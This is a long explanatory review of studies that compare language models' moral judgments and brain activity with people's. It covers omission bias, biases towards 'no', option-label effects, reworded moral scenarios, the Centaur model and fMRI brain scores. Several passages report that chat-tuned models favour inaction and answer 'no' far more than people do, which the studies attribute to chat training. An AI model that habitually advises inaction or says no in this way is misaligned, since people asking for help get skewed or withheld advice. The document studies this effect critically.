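On the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The models had a very large omission bias on questions about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job you hate that benefits many people, while people had hardly any. According to figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

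In their second study, which was preregistered and included 474 people, Cheung and colleagues used logically equivalent versions of the moral dilemmas. The models again preferred inaction. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not show this bias towards "no".

A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. One was whether to leave an important call to help a roommate in trouble. The researchers asked both about doing something and about not doing it, and compared how often each respondent said "yes" and "no". According to 404 Media, the difference averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models, or about two to seven times the human gap.

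Dolan reports that the models also showed a strong omission bias on these everyday dilemmas, but people did not. This is a problem for the shared-concept explanation, because a shared error has to occur under the same conditions in models and people. People prefer inaction in only some dilemmas, so if the models preferred it because they understood harm as people do, their preference should have weakened in the same dilemmas.

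### Chat training as the cause

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version Meta tuned for chat, and Centaur. Centaur's developers made it by training Llama 3.1 on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments (*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, 2025). The chat version had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no", but the base model and Centaur had neither.

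Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models for use as chatbots. If so, the models' omission bias is a training artefact, and its resemblance to the human bias is largely a coincidence. The result is also evidence against the idea that models acquire the bias just by copying human writing, because the base model was trained on a vast amount of that writing and did not show the bias. The moral biases therefore seem to differ in origin from the 32 cognitive biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, which came mainly from pretraining.

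It isn't clear which part of chat training is responsible. Maier told Dolan that developers had caused the biases by training the model on what the company and its users considered good behaviour. Perhaps the people who rate answers consider advice to leave things alone less risky than advice to intervene, in which case their ratings would reward both inaction and answering "no".

The comparison was limited to one family of models, and other companies train theirs differently. A base model might also seem unbiased because it is bad at the task, since random answers would favour neither action nor inaction, and neither "yes" nor "no". Centaur helps check this because it was trained to respond to psychology experiments, but that training might equally have removed biases that the base model had.

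### The word "no" and the judgment behind it

A bias towards "no" might reflect a moral reluctance to approve of things, or just a habit of using that word. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities by testing ten more recent models, most of them at several levels of reasoning, on 20 dilemmas. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, varied which answer came first in the prompt, and in some versions replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

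Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, at −0.91 on a scale where −1 means answering "no" to everything. Most of this (−0.70) came from a preference for the word "no", and the rest (−0.21) from a preference for the last option. With neutral labels, the model was no more inclined to reject what the question proposed than to affirm it, so it apparently had no general reluctance to approve.

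OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had almost the reverse problem. Without reasoning, its bias on ordinary yes-no questions was close to zero, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a score of +0.42. It leaned towards approving when Huang asked whether it approved, and towards opposing when Huang asked whether it opposed. This looks more like a human habit, since survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with statements regardless of content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect. But people may agree because they don't want to contradict whoever wrote the survey, and there is no evidence that Luna's tendency has a similar cause.

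When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, its bias shrank by 0.70. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words, and had other models classify those decisions. The decisions agreed closely with the same models' ratings on numerical scales, with a median correlation of 0.87. The models evidently had fairly stable views that the yes-no format distorted. In Firestone's terms, the distortion is a failure of performance, so it is weak evidence about a model's moral concepts, whether or not people share it.

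Evidence from outside morality could show whether the pull towards "no" is general. Braun asked five older models questions about legal texts, and in English most of them leaned towards "yes", although Braun concluded that they lean towards "no" even when "no" means agreeing. A consistent respondent says "no" to exactly one of "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?", so its "no" answers average 50% over the pair. Four of the models averaged between 35% and 40%, and GPT-4o averaged 51%. Braun compared "no" answers to "do you disagree?", which accept the statement, with how often the models had rejected the statement under a neutral wording, but should have compared them with how often the models had accepted it.

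### Option labels and order

Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters doesn't remove every bias, because models can also prefer particular letters. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined a study by Takemoto that used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto had reported that most of the models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

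Oh and Demberg reproduced Takemoto's results for LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, on 50,000 scenarios. They then changed only the labels of the two options, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now almost always chose (B) or gave no usable answer, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. When they used the original labels but put "Case 2" first, the model strongly preferred "Case 1" whatever it contained.

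A preference for a letter can look like a moral preference if the options are unbalanced, as they were in Takemoto's scenarios. Suppose option (B) spares the younger group in 60% of cases and the older group in 40%. A model that always chooses (B) will appear to favour the young by 20 points. People also favour the young, so a researcher might mistakenly report that the model shares a human value. Using balanced scenarios, Oh and Demberg found that some models chose at random on several characteristics that had seemed to influence their choices.

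Current models are probably much steadier than LLaMa2-7B-chat, as Huang's free-text results suggest. But all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting in Huang's study had at least one measurable bias from the form of the answer. A study comparing people's moral choices with a model's therefore needs to balance the labels and the order, even if the model is new.

### Omission bias on a larger scale

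Cheung and colleagues had only 13 moral dilemmas, too few to compare models in much detail. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 218 in *OMIT the Action*. Each dilemma has two versions with opposite defaults. In one version of a dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for instructions. The model must say whether to have the friend do it. In the other version, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and "yes" both times as action bias. They add that their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better.

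To find difficult dilemmas, the researchers had a language model answer 657 pairs of questions as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept the pairs on which at least two of the philosophers consistently wanted opposite outcomes. Eight models, given no role, answered "no" to both versions in 30% of these pairs, compared with about 12% of a random sample of the rest. The benchmark therefore gives a higher rate of double "no" answers than ordinary moral questions would.

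The rate varied from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash was still inconsistent despite its low rate, since it answered "yes" to both versions 23% of the time. No people took the test, so it can't show whether any model's bias is similar in size to people's.

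OMIT also can't separate omission bias from a bias towards "no", because "no" always means inaction. It is like asking only whether Maya should send the email and whether she should cancel it. In a supplementary test of five more models, GPT-4o had the lowest rate of omission bias, at 6%. GPT-4o was also the one exception to the bias towards "no" in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the preprint of Cheung and colleagues' paper. We would expect this if much of the omission bias that OMIT measures is really a preference for "no", although one model is very weak evidence.

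Lee and colleagues then tried four ways of prompting the original eight models. The table gives the average share of pairs with each result.

| Instruction to the model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
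| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Inconsistent answers can come from chance as well as from a bias towards inaction. A model that tossed a coin would answer "no" to both versions a quarter of the time and "yes" to both just as often, so the difference between the two is a better measure of the bias. On average, this difference disappeared when models thought step by step, but the average combines opposite results. Gemma 3 12B went from strongly favouring "no" to favouring "yes" (10% "no" to both against 23% "yes" to both), while the small Llama still favoured "no" (38% against 8%). Stating a principle first helped most models but raised the small Llama's rate from 49% to 90%.

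Both prompts that made the bias worse ask for a tentative answer at the start. Lee and colleagues suggest that models tend towards inaction when they are uncertain, and that their later reasoning justifies the answer they have already given. If that is right, the bias comes more from how a model answers under pressure than from how it represents harm. People's moral judgments can also change with reflection, so the effect of prompting doesn't rule out a shared cause, but it does mean that comparisons between models and people should specify how much thinking each did.

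### Direction, size and cause

A model can share a bias with people but show it more or less strongly. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined both the direction and the size of such biases, using 62 moral dilemmas and 144 stories about causes from 24 cognitive science papers, with yes-no answers from 25 people for each. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. Because Billy broke a rule, people tend to say he caused this, although it took the weight of both children. In the moral dilemmas, people's judgments depend on factors such as whether the harm was avoidable and whether it was a means to some good or only a side effect.

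Nie and colleagues estimated how far each factor moved the answers of people and of models. For example, if people called a harm permissible 60% of the time when it was a side effect and 40% when it was a means, and a model did so 90% and 85% of the time, the factor would move both in the same direction but would move people four times as far. Models weighed the factors quite differently from people. GPT-4, the closest to people overall, gave the same verdict as they did ("yes", "no" or too close to call) on only 42% of the moral dilemmas and 43% of the causal stories. These models are long obsolete, so the figures are of historical interest, but the method would work equally well on new models.

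Matches in direction are easier to find. *Language Model Moral Competence* describes an experiment by Fränken and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude 2, like people, judged harm less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect, and distinguished avoidable from inevitable harm. But there are only two possible directions, so if both are equally likely for an unrelated system, it will match people half the time. Using 1/2 instead of 1/3 in the earlier calculation, the probability of unrelated processing after five matches would be 6% instead of under 1%. Copying is also an obvious possibility, since philosophers have written about means and side effects for centuries.

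A bias is better evidence when its size matches people's, because an unrelated process is unlikely to come within a few points of people on many different factors. A mismatch is harder to interpret. The chatbots' omission bias was stronger than people's, which suggests that they didn't weigh action against inaction as people do, but they could still have copied the bias. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o was more biased than people when judging competence from faces, and suggests that models may exaggerate biases in their training data.

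Neither the direction nor the size of a bias can identify its cause. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models both blame driverless cars more than human drivers, and they note that models may learn such judgments from human text. For omission bias, the best evidence about the cause comes from comparing base and chat models. If the result of that comparison holds for other model families, a chatbot would have acquired its omission bias from chat training even if the bias were exactly as strong as people's, and the match would not be evidence that it had learned a human concept of harm.

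## Moral ratings: what happens when familiar scenarios are reworded

People disagree about dilemmas, but they largely agree that acts such as leaving a child in a hot car are wrong, so researchers can compare a model's ratings of such acts with a fairly stable human average. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for 464 short scenarios from five earlier papers, rated from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Ratings from GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), which also featured in that year's forum exchange, correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95.

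Dillion and colleagues called this result "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgments might be unusually easy to predict because they depend on a few conspicuous features, such as whether someone acted on purpose and whether there was a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. For instance, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not.

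### Why a high correlation is weak evidence

A correlation of 0.95 sounds like near-perfect agreement, but a very crude model could reach it. Suppose people rate half of the acts in a study at about +3 and the other half at about −3, and the ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 0.7. A model can tell the good acts from the bad ones and nothing more. Within each half, its ratings vary as much as people's but at random. The correlation is the variance that the two sets of ratings share, divided by the total variance:

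r = 3² / (3² + 0.7²) = 9 / 9.49 ≈ 0.95

This model has an even chance of picking the wrong one of any two bad acts as worse. The 464 scenarios probably didn't divide so neatly, and GPT-3.5 may well have done better than this model, but the correlation alone doesn't show that it did.

Correlation also ignores how a model uses the scale. A study led by Matthew Grizzard, which Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises, compared text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 scenarios. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's on 52 of the 60. Bad acts got worse ratings from the models than from people, and good and neutral acts got better ones. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. (Averages over hundreds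 of people will naturally take more values than a single model's answers, so that last contrast is less damning than it looks.)

### Thirty edited scenarios

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to the scenarios' wording or their meaning. They reworded 30 of the 464 scenarios to mean something different while keeping nearly the same words, in one case changing a single letter. They reasoned that if models go by the wording, the edits should affect people's ratings much more than the models'.

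Some of the 374 people in the study rated the original scenarios, and the others rated the edited versions. Four models rated both: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, which is based on Llama 3.1. The table shows average ratings before and after some of the edits.

| Act | Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" to "rightfully" convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
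| Setting traps to kill animals | stray cats to rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Trying to win a marathon | taking a shortcut on the course to running on it | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Shielding something from falling debris | their partner to their money | 3.12 → 0.00 | 4.00 → 3.85 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard | to shame him to to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |

People's average rating changed sign in eight of the 30 pairs, but GPT-4o-mini's never did. The model did respond to some of the edits, rating killing rats much less harshly than killing cats, but its rating hardly changed on most pairs.

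The next table gives each model's correlation with people and the average size of its shifts. For comparison, people's ratings shifted by 2.20 points on average.

| Model | Both rate the originals | Model rates originals, people rate edited versions | Both rate the edited versions | Model's average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
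| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Schröder and colleagues give GPT-3.5's result on the edited scenarios as 0.46 in their significance tests. The 0.51 in their correlation table is easy to mistake for this result because the cell next to it is empty.

The middle column of correlations is a baseline that shows how well each model would have done by repeating its original ratings. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from reading the edits, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than its baseline. Llama and Centaur gained a little.

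An even cruder baseline does about as well. People's average ratings of the 30 original scenarios were all either −1.96 or lower, or 2.40 or higher. Suppose a rater knew only which originals were good and which were bad, gave one score to all the good ones and another to all the bad ones, and gave each edited version the same score as its original. Based on the published averages, this rater's correlation with people would be 0.99 on the originals and 0.52 on the edited versions. GPT-4o-mini's correlations were 0.99 and 0.53. So the near-perfect agreement on the originals is no evidence that the model ranked the good acts among themselves, or the bad ones, as people do.

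### Were the edits fair?

Some of the edited scenarios are absurd. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone offers to help an elderly neighbour paint his dog. Internet text is full of slips, so a model might reasonably treat the odd wording as a mistake and rate the usual sentence instead. The instructions told both people and models that surprising words "are not errors", so a model that silently corrected them was not following its instructions, which is a different failing from not understanding harm.

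This objection doesn't cover every case. Running on the course during a marathon in order to win is normal, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.90. The campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners is unusual but clear.

People also disagreed more about the edited versions, but sampling error is far too small to explain shifts of 2.20 points. With a typical standard deviation of about 2.2 and roughly 187 people per version, the standard error of each average is only about 0.16 points. A more serious worry is that an average may mix different readings of the same sentence. The rating of 0.48 for shaving the elder could combine people who took the sentence literally with people who suspected a trick or thought he hadn't agreed to it.

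### A repetition with clearer edits

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied with 72 original scenarios and 72 rewordings of their own. Their edits changed morally relevant features, such as how much harm an act caused or whether it was intentional, but were meant to keep each situation sensible. They collected ratings from 727 people and four models, the newest being GPT-5, from August 2025. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or 0.98 on the originals, and at between 0.89 (GPT-3.5) and 0.95 (GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B) on the rewordings. The models' errors were not significantly larger on the rewordings than on the originals.

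GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did badly on one set of edits and well on the other, so the age of the models can't be the main reason for the earlier collapse. Something about the edits made the difference, and it may have been how confusing they were. When Dillion and colleagues asked people how confusing the scenarios were, the 2025 study's originals averaged 1.45 and its edited versions 2.70, while their own rewordings averaged 1.58.

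Dillion and colleagues then tested how much of the models' poor performance this explained. On the 2025 scenarios, the models' errors were 1.08 points larger for the edited versions than for the originals. Allowing for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63, which was still statistically significant. Also allowing for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was not significant. They conclude that unstable human judgments were probably responsible for much of the poor performance. That may be right, but with only 30 pairs, the confidence interval around 0.44 runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with both no remaining gap and the full original one. As they acknowledge, people may also disagree because a case is truly contested, and a model that fails on contested cases has a weakness.

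The other possible explanation is that the 2026 rewordings were easier for a crude rater, one that only sorts acts into good and bad. That sorting didn't help much with the 2025 edits, which pushed most human averages towards the middle of the scale. If most of the 2026 rewordings were still clearly good or clearly bad, even a crude model would do well on them. Dillion and colleagues give no separate figure for GPT-5 on the 30 older pairs, so it isn't clear whether it would have accounted for the word "rightfully". GPT-5 did predict well which scenarios people would find confusing, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5.

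Newer models aren't necessarily more like people, either. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study which found that training models to be helpful assistants makes them worse at mimicking people, and that this effect grows with each generation.

### Comparing the changes themselves

To avoid the crude rater's advantage, researchers can ignore the ratings and compare how far each edit moves them. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with dilemmas in which an act breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They edited each dilemma in up to three ways: by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, by describing the victims' suffering vividly, or by turning a stranger into a relative. For each edit they calculated

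shift = P(break the rule | edited dilemma) − P(break the rule | original dilemma)

Nearly all of the 22 models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people in a smaller survey shifted the same way. Making the victim a relative had the largest effect on people (12 points) and spelling out the benefits had the smallest (8 points), but the order was reversed for the models on average.

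How often a model agreed with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to how closely its shifts matched theirs. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict as people on 65% of the originals, and its shifts on the emotional edits had a correlation of 0.50 with people's. OpenHermes, a small and much older model, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but the correlation for its shifts was 0.61.

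These correlations are rough because the survey covered only 20 dilemmas. With so few, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance. The human data are also noisy. If the 132 people were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 saw each one, and the sampling error in a single human shift would be around 12 points, as large as the shifts. Even a model that shared people's concepts exactly could not correlate highly with such noisy data. The averages over all 20 dilemmas are more reliable, and they suggest that models and people give different weight to family.

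### Centaur: a model trained to imitate people

Of all the models, Centaur should have been the most likely to change its ratings as people did on the 30 edited scenarios. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it from Llama 3.1 and Psych-101, a dataset of plain-English transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original count. During training, only the words that recorded a person's choice counted towards the model's score, so it could improve only by predicting what people chose, including their bad choices.

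This makes Centaur the clearest case of copying. Its training data includes human errors by design, so no shared concept is needed to explain why it repeats them. For agreement attraction, researchers would have to search the training text to learn whether it contains the errors.

Centaur's makers tested in several ways whether it could predict behaviour in experiments it had never seen, which would be more interesting. The table converts their results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made.

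| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar experiments, new people | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | Not tested |

One test replaced the spaceships in a Psych-101 task with magic carpets. Another used a gambling task with three options, while Psych-101 has experiments with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. A third tested logical reasoning, which Psych-101 doesn't cover at all. Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment outside its training data, including one on moral decisions.

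Binz and colleagues see this as evidence that Centaur captures human behaviour in general, and they hope psychologists will use it to develop theories. The results show that Centaur learned more than a list of answers, but they are strongest where the new task closely resembles an old one. The logic problems were based on a law school admission test that traditionally has five options per question. If these problems also had five, a model that gave every option a 20% chance would have predicted people's choices slightly better than Centaur did.

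Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that its success is unsurprising, since transformers are good at extracting statistical regularities and Psych-101 contains many of them. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues praise the dataset but argue that Centaur contributes little to a theory of cognition, partly because it isn't constrained by human limits. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025) reports that critics have pointed to its superhuman memory for digits.

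Wei Liu and Nai Ding suspected that Centaur wasn't relying on the text of the questions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they replaced the usual instructions with "Please choose option A." A model that followed the text would then choose A every time, whatever people had chosen in the original experiment. Ding compares Centaur to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers. A good score won't reveal the problem if the test questions allow the same tricks as the practice questions.

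*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) looks at the spaceship task, in which a player chooses a ship, which usually flies to a particular planet, and then searches for treasure. Some players plan ahead, using what they know about where the ships go, while others just repeat choices that led to treasure last time. Centaur reproduces the human mixture of the two styles, but according to this analysis it has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by planning. If so, it has learned to reproduce planners' choices without planning.

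Centaur's training on ten million human choices made no visible difference on the edited moral scenarios. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.61 and Llama's did at 0.64, a negligible gap with 30 items, and the two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.92. Evidently, Centaur didn't learn from its training to respond to a change of meaning as people do. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the training data didn't cover moral decision-making. But a model that had learned how people think, rather than what they choose in certain experiments, should have been able to handle these scenarios too.

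### How a concept extends to new cases

Agreement on a finite set of items doesn't establish how a concept applies to other items. "It is good to free prisoners" and "it is good to free innocent people" both fit the original prisoner scenario, and both would fit a thousand more scenarios about wrongful convictions. Changing one word to make the prisoner guilty distinguishes the two rules, because only the second predicts that the rating will fall. Edited items are therefore a stronger test than familiar ones. Avitan and Golan recommended choosing images on which models disagree for the same reason.

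A full test also needs the opposite kind of edit, which changes the wording but should not change the judgment. Otherwise a model could pass by reacting strongly to every edit. Someone also has to check that both kinds of edit work as intended. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) changed the narrator or trivial details of real disputes from Reddit, and had two reviewers check 100 of the edits. Both judged that all 100 preserved the moral conflict. A similar check might have caught the problem with the mosquito in the lift in the 2025 study. Edits also become less useful after publication because models can train on the published pairs, including the 30 about Person X.

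Passing such a test still wouldn't show that a model draws the same conclusions from its judgment as people do. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with people on a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. In different versions, the doctor keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Across the four versions, the models' average ratings of the doctor's character correlated at 0.90 or more with those of 125 people.

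The same respondents also rated the doctor's motives on a six-point scale. They rated the wish to help others about the same whether the doctor reported the fraud or kept quiet (a change of −0.01), but rated hostility towards colleagues higher if the doctor reported it (+0.66). All five models rated the wish to help higher when the doctor reported the fraud, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, and their ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently. Even on character, the models matched people less closely than the correlations suggested. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, yet it rated the doctor who went to the newspaper no better than the one who kept quiet.

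This was a single story, and some models gave the top rating so often that comparisons between their scores are uncertain. But the difference in motives concerns which ratings change at all, so it doesn't depend on how harshly anyone uses the scale. A system that used these models to predict whom people would trust after such a report could correctly predict how people judge the doctor's character and still miss their suspicion.

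## Brain recordings: does model activity resemble human brain activity?

Even if the models had agreed with people about the doctor's motives, they could have reached those answers differently. To study the processing more directly, researchers compare the activity inside a model with recordings of human brains responding to the same words or pictures. In the 2023 forum exchange, the commenter who disagreed with the post relied on such studies.

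Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) argue in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* that if a language model learns grammar without built-in rules, this is evidence that such rules aren't strictly necessary, even if nothing inside the model resembles a brain. To explain how people actually use language, however, a model must take in the same kind of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour, and have internal workings that correspond to the brain's at some suitable level of abstraction. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current language models fall short of these requirements.

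### How a brain score works

Most of the studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, an indirect and fairly slow sign of brain activity. A volunteer lies in a scanner and reads or listens to a text while the scanner takes a picture of the brain about every two seconds. The readings at each small location in the brain rise and fall as the text goes on. Some studies instead use electrodes on patients' brains, which give much faster readings but from very few people.

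The researchers give the same text to a language model and record the activity of one of its layers. For GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, this activity is a list of 1,600 numbers for each token. Each picture of the brain spans several words, so the researchers average or add up the lists for those words. They also allow a few seconds for the blood to respond. They use part of the text to fit a regression, which finds the weighted sum of the model's numbers that best predicts the readings at each brain location. They then apply those weights to the model's numbers for the held-back text and correlate the predictions with the actual readings.

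Even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the readings are noisy. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation they could reasonably expect. One way to do this, which *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (2025) describes, is to predict some people's brain activity from other people's. Then

brain score = correlation on unseen text / noise ceiling

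Suppose a model's predictions correlate with the readings at 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.32. The brain score is 0.24/0.32, or 0.75. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the model explains 0.75², or about 56%, of the variance that any model could explain, rather than 75%. A model that reached the ceiling would explain only 0.32², or about 10%, of the total variance in the readings.

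Another method, representational similarity analysis, needs no regression. A researcher measures how different the brain's responses to each pair of sentences are, does the same for the model, and correlates the two sets of differences. For example, take three sentences about a theft, a robbery and a picnic. In the brain, the difference might be 0.2 between the theft and the robbery, 0.9 between the theft and the picnic, and 0.8 between the robbery and the picnic. If the model's differences are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, the two sets correlate at 0.96, because both systems group the crimes together. (A real study with 243 sentences has 29,403 pairs.)

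This is closer to a test of shared concepts, because concepts sort cases into kinds. A regression is an easier test to pass, because it can ignore most of a model's activity and use whichever numbers improve its predictions. The adjustments in Avitan and Golan's odd-one-out study had the same drawback.

### Early results

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) calculated brain scores for 43 models. The recordings came from ten people reading short passages in a scanner, five people with electrodes reading single sentences, and five people listening to stories in a scanner. GPT-2 XL scored close to 100% on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories. Models that predicted the next word better tended to have higher brain scores (average correlation 0.44). Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction is fundamental to how the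 brain understands language.

The ceilings were low, at 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A model that scored near 100% on the sentences therefore explained about 3% of the variance in the readings. Untrained models with random weights also scored well above chance.

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022) reported that GPT-2's surprisal correlated with neural signals. It also found that GPT-2's representations of words in context predicted brain activity better than static ones, which give a word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. The static ones also predicted activity in many language areas.

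Much of this research still uses GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards. One reason is probably that computing a brain score requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies generally don't provide for their leading models.

### Simpler explanations for the scores

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same three sets of recordings. They found that the 2021 results depended heavily on how Schrimpf and colleagues had divided the text. The earlier study had randomly split the sentences into one set for fitting the regression and another for testing it, so both sets contained sentences from the same passage. Readings taken close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A regression can therefore do well just by predicting that each reading will resemble its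 neighbours.

To measure this effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained no language. It represented nearby moments in the same passage as similar and different passages as unrelated. When they divided the text at random, this model predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they kept each passage, sentence or story together, its score necessarily fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but not to zero.

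How the text was divided even changed which layers looked most like the brain. In the passage data, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers did best when the text was divided at random, and its middle layers did best when it wasn't. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same problem, found that the layers' scores under the two methods had correlations of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in another.

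Hadidi and colleagues then asked how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining success simple features could explain. The features were a word's or sentence's position in the text, the number of words and, for the passages, a static word model called GloVe. They calculated

share accounted for = 1 − (variance explained by both together − variance explained by the simple features) / variance explained by GPT-2 XL

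If GPT-2 XL explains 5.0% of the variance, the simple features explain 4.6% and both together explain 5.3%, then GPT-2 XL adds 0.7 points. That is 14% of its 5.0 points, so the simple features account for the other 86%. The actual results were similar:

| Recordings | Share that simple features account for | Brain locations where GPT-2 XL adds something |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | Over 85% | 3.4% |
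| Sentences | Over 80% | 4.7% |
| Stories | Nearly 100% | None |

Position and the number of words, without GloVe, accounted for more than 98% of the brain activity that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained. The link between how well models predict words and how well they predict brain activity disappeared among models that take context into account. It had been significant only when the comparison included two static word models, which scored low on both.

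GPT-2 XL's activity may still be related to meaning. In the sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the meaning builds up, so a feature that only counts words can predict activity related to understanding. Large models are also at a disadvantage when there are few recordings, because a regression with 1,600 weights can easily fit noise. Hadidi and colleagues note that studies with more people and longer, more natural stories often find that models that predict words better also predict brain activity better.

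### Meaning without word order

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* by testing each regression on a whole section of the recording that was left out when fitting it. They compared scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French with a multilingual version of BERT, a Google model from 2018. The model predicted activity in many of the same brain regions in all three languages. The correlations were tiny, averaging at most 0.038 in any large brain network before correction for noise, but they were statistically reliable.

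If the model processed language in the same stages as the brain, its early layers should best predict the regions that handle sound, and its later layers the regions that handle meaning. Yang and colleagues found no such progression, although the model's representations changed steadily from layer to layer. The highest prediction scores were in the primary auditory cortex, even though the model received only text. Perhaps the scores partly reflected when words occurred rather than what they meant.

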